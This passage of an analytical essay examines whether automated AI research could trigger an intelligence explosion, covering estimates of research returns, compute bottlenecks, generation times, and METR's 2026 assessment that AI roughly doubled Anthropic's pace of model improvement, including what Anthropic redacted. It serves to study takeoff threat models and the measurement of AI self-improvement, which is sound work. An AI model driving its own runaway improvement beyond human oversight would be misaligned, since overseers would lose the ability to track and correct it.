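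Todd says he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends. He had also forgotten that on tests like these, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. *AI 2027* predicted that the faster trend would continue, which explains much of its success without assuming that AI was improving itself.

Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

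Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, but he relies on the team's own figure of 70–90%. The team and the superforecasters also mostly answered different questions. For instance, *AI 2027* made no prediction about FrontierMath, so it could not be wrong about it, as Todd was. A fair ranking would need someone outside the team to score everyone on the same questions.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not have a large effect on economic output or employment by now, even though AI improved much faster than they expected.

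## Measuring whether automated AI research would speed itself up

The one-year takeoff in *AI 2027* depends on guesses about how fast AI would improve once it did the research itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect far slower change, but they have said that full automation of AI research would make their view more likely to be wrong. Both sides therefore care whether each improvement would take more or less time than the last once AI does the research.

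Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that each side write down a curve of returns and commit to it. Economists have since summarized much of that curve in a few numbers and begun to estimate them. The estimates are rough and mostly come from years when people did the research, but a critic can now say which number is wrong and by how much.

### The threshold at r = 1

The main number is *r*, the returns to research effort, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software that is twice as efficient does the same work with half the computing power. Suppose 1,000 researcher-years have gone into AI software so far. The next 1,000 would make it four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5.

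If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so the next doubling takes more work. If doubling cumulative research effort produces r doublings of efficiency, then cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency once. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. If twice as many researchers get twice as much done, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

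With r at 1.5, each doubling needs about 1.59 times as much work as the last but has twice the workforce, so it takes about 79% as long. With r at 0.8, each doubling needs about 2.38 times as much work, so it takes about 119% as long. With r at 1, the work and the workforce both double, so the pace stays constant.

These differences compound quickly. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take about 20 months when r is 1.5, just under four years when r is 1, and more than nine years when r is 0.8. With r at 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 22 months, which is impossible, so r must fall below 1 at some point. Nobody knows how far off that point is. Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI takes over the research,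 which equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

Automating AI research could cause a large burst of progress even if r is below 1, because it would add a huge workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of that workforce. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses something like 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. The leading companies employ a few thousand. If r is below 1, the burst would fade instead of building on itself. So an acceleration while automation is under way, like the one METR estimated at Anthropic in November 2026, doesn't by itself show that r is above 1.

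A high r would count against Hanson and sceptics of AI self-improvement such as Naam, who makes his own estimate of the feedback loop. It wouldn't help decide between Yudkowsky and Christiano, since both expect an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, you need to know how fast research effort grew in a field and how fast its software improved. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They used the number of published papers as a proxy for effort, and earlier estimates of how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given performance had fallen as a measure of software improvement.

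*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists most of their figures alongside other published ones. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range in 2025, and Davidson and Houlden used computer vision for their Forethought model. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess in 2024.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
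| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the language-model range from Ho and Whitfill lies wholly above it, and barely. If probability is spread evenly over Davidson and Houlden's range on a logarithmic scale, about 58% of it is above 1. The estimate of r for chess is below 1, and chess has the best record of results, with program ratings for every year, while the other fields have only an average growth rate. However, chess engines are very different from language models.

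Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models use "residual connections", an idea inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out papers on vision. Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, based on spending and staff at OpenAI since late 2022. Computing power for research grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency about threefold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight because it takes about two-thirds of the research budget. On those figures r is about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1, whereas the estimate from paper counts was above it.

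This measure leaves out academics, whose ideas OpenAI also uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and bring r back up. A correction that small can reverse the answer, which is a good reason not to rely on any single estimate.

Growth in computing power probably biases the historical estimates upward, because some ideas help only at large scale. In one set of experiments that Tadepalli cites, researchers retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes that help more as models get bigger. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips couldn't rely on growing scale to make its ideas more effective.

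Other biases run in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equal to some larger number of worse ones. Chan and colleagues point out that mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, however many of them there are, in which case smarter AI would help more than the estimates imply.

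Knowing r isn't enough to tell how quickly progress would speed up. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's figures, which gives an r of about 1.4, and calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the averages also imply that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. With the same r, a tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years if twice as many researchers got twice as much done, and more than three and a half years if they duplicated so much of each other's work that they got only 1.4 times as much done.

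Another weakness of the equation is that it puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. Economists built it for an economy in which research grows by a few percent a year. It implies that infinitely many researchers would finish everything in five minutes, but in practice they would have to wait for their experiments to run.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce computing power?

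Automated AI researchers need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. Better software can increase the number of researchers, but it doesn't add chips. The strongest objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is that this fixed supply of chips could hold back research. How much it would do so depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by using 2% more of it per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by designing fewer and better experiments. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input increasingly limits research output. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions,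 like left and right shoes.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for a software explosion in each case. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is the familiar one that r exceeds 1. If it is below 1, adding AI researchers eventually stops helping, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

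To estimate the elasticity, they collected data on wages, staff numbers, computing prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They then looked at how the companies changed their mix of researchers and computing power as the relative prices of the two changed.

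They used two models. The baseline model uses the total computing power available for research and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes. The "frontier experiments" model instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest training run, and it gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

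Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies put more of their money into it, as you'd expect if it can substitute for researchers' labor. But experiments near the frontier became more expensive relative to wages, because frontier models grew so fast. Companies still put more of their money into research computing, as if they had no good alternative.

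The frontier model seems more realistic, since an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, but its data are weaker. Companies rarely say how much computing power goes to research, so Whitfill and Wu took a reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024, one part research to three parts training, and applied it to every company in every year. This effectively assumes that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The baseline estimate is also weak, because it uses only 27 data points.

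Better software loosens the bottleneck by itself only if experiments can stay the same size. In that case, doubling training efficiency gives you twice as many experiments along with twice as many researchers, because each experiment takes less compute. If experiments have to keep up with the frontier, the bottleneck remains, because the same improvement makes the frontier model more powerful and raises the size of experiment you need.

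Predicting large results from small tests would also help. A company that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. In the frontier model, though, a one-off gain doesn't remove the bottleneck, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at making these predictions.

Ho and Whitfill also consider a middle case in which the elasticity is exactly 1. Adding researchers then always helps, but only in proportion to labour's share of research, which is about one-third. This divides every estimate of r by three, so even the language-model figure falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

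A bottleneck can rule out runaway acceleration and still allow very fast progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an elasticity of about 0.83, which makes the inputs mild complements. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold, which is a year of progress every 12 days. With an elasticity of 0.6, the same formula gives a speed-up of about threefold. So the size of the elasticity matters a great deal even when everyone agrees that it's below 1.

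Davidson faced the same lack of evidence when he built his 2023 model. The model forecast a continuous but fast takeoff, with about even odds that AI would go from 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years. He and several later modellers put the elasticity of substitution between research tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on figures for labour and capital in the wider economy.

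### How long one trip round the loop takes

Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, found a different problem with the standard equations. They treat AI as improving continuously, but a new system can't help build the next one until it is finished. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*.

Ord proves that a singularity, meaning infinite progress in a finite time, requires ability to grow without limit over successive rounds and the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite total. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter and so on meet the time condition, because infinitely many of them fit into two years. Rounds of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but they fail the condition because their total grows without limit. If rounds have any minimum length, a singularity is impossible, however much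 each round achieves.

Shrinking doubling times don't necessarily mean that an AI's ability will become infinite in a finite time. If every round takes three months, and successive rounds double the AI's ability once, then twice, then four times, and so on, the average doubling time falls from three months to six weeks to three weeks and keeps falling. But there are still only four rounds a year, so the AI's ability is finite after any number of years. Ord adds that monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be faster than exponential without being the start of a singularity.

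In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, chip designers run on their own chips, and each round takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This passes Ord's test, but Ord thinks real loops can't keep halving in length. A company can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving the way it trains models takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would soon run out of gains if nothing else changed.

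He instead expects progress to start at the speed of human research, speed up as AI shortens the loop, settle into a much faster but steady exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

Hardly anyone expects infinite progress, so the theorem alone refutes almost nobody. But the generation time still affects how fast finite progress can be. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more. If every round of improvement needed a three-month run, four rounds would fit in a year. Three years of AI progress at recent rates is a thousandfold gain, so fitting it into that year would require a gain of nearly sixfold per round. Fitting in ten years of progress would require more than 300-fold per round. A sixfold gain sounds hard but conceivable, and a 300-fold gain much less so.

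This also bears on the question Cotra put to Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021, whether AI might go from below human level to far above it in two hours or in two years. Two hours is possible only if an AI can make most of the improvement by changing an existing model, without a new training run for each step. Companies do keep improving models after the main training run, and better methods could shorten the runs themselves, but Chan and colleagues say the limits of both are unclear.

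Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he takes the possibility seriously.

### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

The estimates of r assume that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli considers the earlier period, when people still do part of it, and finds that "better software" combines two things. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks.

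Efficiency and capability each have their own returns, which work much like r, and in Tadepalli's model an explosion needs both to be above 1. In the long run, the lower of the two sets the pace. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI needs almost no compute for the tasks it can do, but progress is held up by the people doing the rest. If only capability improves quickly, AI can do nearly every task, but a fixed stock of chips has to cover all of them and the number of AI researchers never grows.

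To measure efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed task has fallen. Three imply that efficiency grows between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, which comes from the retraining experiments and leaves out gains that depend on scale, implies growth of only about 9% a year. The pooled figure is 2.5-fold. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency has grown only slightly faster than research effort, with returns of 1.07.

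Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. Based on how long METR's test tasks take people, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work still left to humans. After removing the part of the trend due to more computing power, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45.

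| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations, run with inputs that span the published evidence, in which both returns exceed 1. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely, and AI with better research judgement than any human, which could make one more likely.

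I would trust the capability figure least.

METR's tasks take people at most about 16 hours, while real research projects can last for months. If more of the remaining work lies in very long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates less of it, perhaps 30%, the bottom of Tadepalli's range. The efficiency estimate matters more for the result, though. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, and learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

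### What company records could settle

Nearly everyone who has tried to estimate these numbers complains about the data. The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Anton Korinek, and Eth and Davidson. They think the evidence, though preliminary and mixed, suggests that an explosion is possible. Hanson, Naam, Narayanan and Kapoor aren't among them, so the paper doesn't represent the whole debate. But a sceptic could agree with its list of unknowns.

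They don't know whether experiments have to grow with frontier training runs. They have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold progress back, and no data on which research tasks will resist automation longest. They also don't know how far AI can get without new human data. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace past 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the results. The same may be true of AI research, since an AI can test whether a change helps. It may not be true of biology and other fields that depend on slow or costly experiments.

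AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. With several years of such figures, Whitfill and Wu wouldn't have to apply one company's ratio to every company. Chan and colleagues also want to know what fraction of research contributions comes from AI and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. They cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Ord would add generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

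| Quantity | Would support a fast takeoff | Would support a slow takeoff | Can anyone measure it before full automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Well above 1 | Below 1 | Partly, from human research, but AI researchers may face different returns |
| Elasticity between researchers and computing power | Above 1 | Close to 0 | Yes, with company budgets or controlled experiments |
| Generation time | Falls to days or less | Stays at months | Yes for today's value, but not for how low it can go |
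| Efficiency returns | Well above 1 | Below 1 | Yes, by tracking the computing power needed for fixed tasks |
| Capability returns | Well above 1 | Below 1 | Yes, with a representative list of research tasks |
| Room for improvement in software | Many factors of ten | Few | No |

The "slow" values in the table mostly favour the kind of slow takeoff that needs new chips and factories. They are also consistent with no takeoff at all, and these measurements can't distinguish between the two.

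Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from statistics on past research, and that experiments would now teach them more. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group discovers, which would test the elasticity directly. It could also check how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. One reader doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and would rather track the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as AI's need for so many examples. Ho and Whitfill also admit that testing whether an idea works at the frontier requires paying for a frontier training run, which only a handful of companies can do.

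## METR's 2026 measurement of faster AI progress at Anthropic

AI companies hold most of the evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examine some of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that help from AI was now the main reason. Nobody has published a more direct measurement of the feedback loop at the centre of the takeoff debate, but outsiders can check very little of it.

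### What METR saw

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen staff interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free AI access, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

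The most useful data were about models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. A model can spend months helping to build its successor before the public hears of it, so release dates alone distort the pace of progress. Mowshowitz points out that if you look only at public models, you can argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. The data on unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

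METR didn't test those models itself, and had not asked to. It worked from Anthropic's records and from what the staff said about them.

### A rate of 1.9

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Roughly speaking, a model gets a high score by doing well on tests that other models fail. METR fitted one line to the scores up to October 2025 and another to the scores since. The second line rises 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

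That interval understates the overall uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on the scale. A pupil whose exam marks go from 50 to 60 and then from 60 to 80 has doubled their rate of improvement in marks, but not necessarily in learning, because the last twenty marks could be easier to get than the first ten. Similarly, METR's index of AI ability depends on assumptions about how hard the test tasks are relative to each other. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

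When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its scores might be more reliable.

LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. These pairs are probably versions of the same underlying models, so the graph has fewer independent data points than it seems to.

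A company can get a one-time jump in capability by training a bigger model, but a lasting change in the rate of progress needs a continuing cause, such as AI that keeps getting better at research. METR thought the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible, and dprkay's version also includes a lasting change, though a smaller one.

The public benchmark data alone could reasonably support almost any estimate from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR also used other evidence to reach its estimate of "about twice," which most of the team shared. They said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

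### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace of progress doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. METR's only confident claim about the cause was that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change.

The 80% is a subjective and uncertain estimate. Measuring AI's effect would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have moved without it, and no company will give up AI for a year to find out. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, which is the kind of effect you'd expect from AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic also seems to have progressed slowly for a period before late 2025,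 and any recovery from that would look like acceleration whether or not AI helped.

The timing makes the attribution even harder. METR thought other factors played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the difference a year later. If both judgments are right, the other factors' contribution must have shrunk as AI's grew, because the pace stayed at about twice the old rate. That could well have happened, but the index can't confirm it because it measures only the total.

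AI at Anthropic still mostly assists people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to list what it had seen but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also missing. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the project and didn't see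 the full version.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even the full report wouldn't settle the matter because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence could be read in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

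Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that.

Anthropic's public version had already been less precise than its private one once before. The risk report it published in August described the gain in research speed from AI as large but still below a factor of two, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa reports that METR worked out from the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it had a fair reason not to round up, but "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

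The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had passed the doubling threshold. On 10 November, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

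### Developers who felt faster

For more than a year before METR's 2026 measurement, people had been trying to measure how much AI helps with research. Their results ranged from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain.

METR found the slowdown in a randomised trial of experienced open-source developers, described in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each of 246 programming tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to need 24% less time, and experts had forecast savings of 38–39%, according to a summary on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown. Even afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

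This result applied to the tools of early 2025, used by people who knew their own code very well, and it went out of date quickly. By February, follow-up data from METR (2026) showed a small speed-up instead, though many people who expected AI to help them were reluctant to take part. The trial's method stopped working because the tools had become too useful to give up.

The trial's lasting finding is the gap between how much developers thought AI sped them up and how much it actually did. When an Anthropic system card reported that heavy users of its AI estimated their own speed-up at a median of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times, a commenter on wunan's LessWrong post didn't believe it and cited the trial. Engineers at AI companies may be better judges than the developers of 2025 were, since they have more practice, but nobody has shown that they are. *My picture of the present in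 AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, gave a much lower estimate. It put the speed-up for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times by the time of writing.

METR had complained about surveys too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on asking staff how useful the model was. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence. It also warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research, and six months later it reported such an acceleration.

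By October 2026 staff were reporting far bigger gains. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. If staff overestimated by the same proportion as the developers in the trial, they were actually about 8 times as fast. But there's no reason to think the error stays the same size as the tools change.

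### Eight times the code

Counting code avoids relying on self-reports. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what this implies about research. Coding is only part of the job, so research output need not have risen by the same factor.

In the simplest version of Kwa's model, researchers spend half their time coding, and a percentage increase in code raises their output as much as the same percentage increase in everything else they do. Multiplying code by eight then multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This result barely changes if coding and other work substitute for each other somewhat better or worse than the model assumes, because researchers would shift their time to compensate.

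The estimate changes a lot if the new code is worth less than the old. AI tends to write longer code, and it leads people to add small tools and extra tests that they would never have written by hand. Suppose the code is 50% longer for the same purpose, and half of what remains has little value. The eightfold increase then becomes 2.7-fold, and the researcher is only about 1.6 times as productive. Kwa thought the true figure was probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5, and noted that others at METR disagreed.

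A company's research also needs computing power for experiments, so it speeds up by less than 2.5 times when its researchers work 2.5 times as fast. Kwa used a formula in which labour counts for slightly more than half. By that formula, his figure of 2.5 becomes a research speedup of about 1.7, and research speed doubles when researchers are about 3.5 times as productive. In July he guessed that this doubling could happen within the next year or so. METR estimated that it had happened, or nearly happened, by October.

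Code output has since risen so much that it is hard to interpret. According to Infobae's report on the company's October securities filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Under the same square-root rule, that would make a researcher nearly seven times as productive. This figure and the earlier one have different baselines, but such a steep rise suggests that a growing share of the code is work nobody would once have bothered to do.

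### The share of research that AI does

Companies also publish estimates of how much research AI does without much help. Anthropic's figure had risen to 26% by August 2026, but it comes from ratings by the company's own models, which is a weakness. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from this trend that Claude would lead most research by the middle of 2027 and that research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

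A share like this is a limited measure of speed. If AI did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% as fast as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. If AI doubled the pace at Anthropic, most of its effect must have come from helping with work that people still lead, which the headline figure doesn't count.

OpenAI published more concrete figures in November. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The tasks came from researchers' actual work, so the results are better evidence than a benchmark. But researchers probably hand over harder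 tasks as the agents improve, so the success rate could rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

The figures so far measure quite different things:

| Measure | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | 19% longer with AI | Time per task for experienced open-source developers |
| Anthropic's code, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times as much | Code merged per contributor per day |
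| Kwa's estimate from that code | About 2.5 times | Output of one researcher |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | About 12 times | Staff's own sense of their speed |
| METR's assessment, October 2026 | About 2 times | How fast the models improve on well-specified tasks |

### Why a doubling needs much faster researchers

Cotra shows how staff could work ten times as fast while the company's models improve only twice as fast. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms, and AI has sped up only the progress in algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Because it is uncertain how much of the change came from AI, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

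Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people. If both count equally and the computing power for experiments grows only as fast as before, researchers' labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9.

Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Accounting for this brings Cotra to about 10 times today. She says the figure is very uncertain but fits surprisingly well with the Slack polls. I would not put much weight on that match.

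Equally sensible inputs could give 4 or 20, and people answered the polls by clicking on emoji. The more important point doesn't depend on the exact inputs. A company whose researchers are only twice as productive won't see its models improve twice as fast. If METR is right about both the pace and its cause, AI is making the researchers much more than twice as productive.

### A harder thing to measure

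On 20 November METR published a second note, this time on publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than its old ones, and others with no clear-cut answer.

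The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Training by trial and reward is hard to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where you may not learn for months whether you chose well.

Anthropic had described the same gap in an essay on AI that builds itself, writing that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still far behind at choosing goals. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, welcomed METR's new tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short on them. He deserves some credit for that. But a test on which every model scores zero can't show whether they are close to succeeding, so the result is more useful as a baseline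 for measuring later progress than as evidence of who is right.

METR's older measure also has a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. So an AI needs to improve much less to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones, even though both are tenfold gains.

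This counters the usual worry that METR's chart exaggerates. If a model family's time horizon kept doubling at a steady rate through both stretches, the models would actually have been improving faster in the second, but the chart's units would hide the acceleration and show a straight line. Anthropic's index presents the same difficulty, except that here it could lead you to see too little acceleration instead of too much.

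### Who expected this

By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has written widely about how AI speeds up AI research, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR said 1.3 was the lowest figure that would not surprise it. If the true figure is near 2, AI added at least twice as much speed as Greenblatt expected.

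Greenblatt had some reason for caution. A year earlier, he had seen decent arguments that progress would be very fast in 2025, with AI handling eight-hour tasks by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that this hadn't happened. Time horizons were doubling every 135 days, which he considered somewhat but not much faster than the historical average of about 210. The larger acceleration seems to have begun just after he stopped expecting it.

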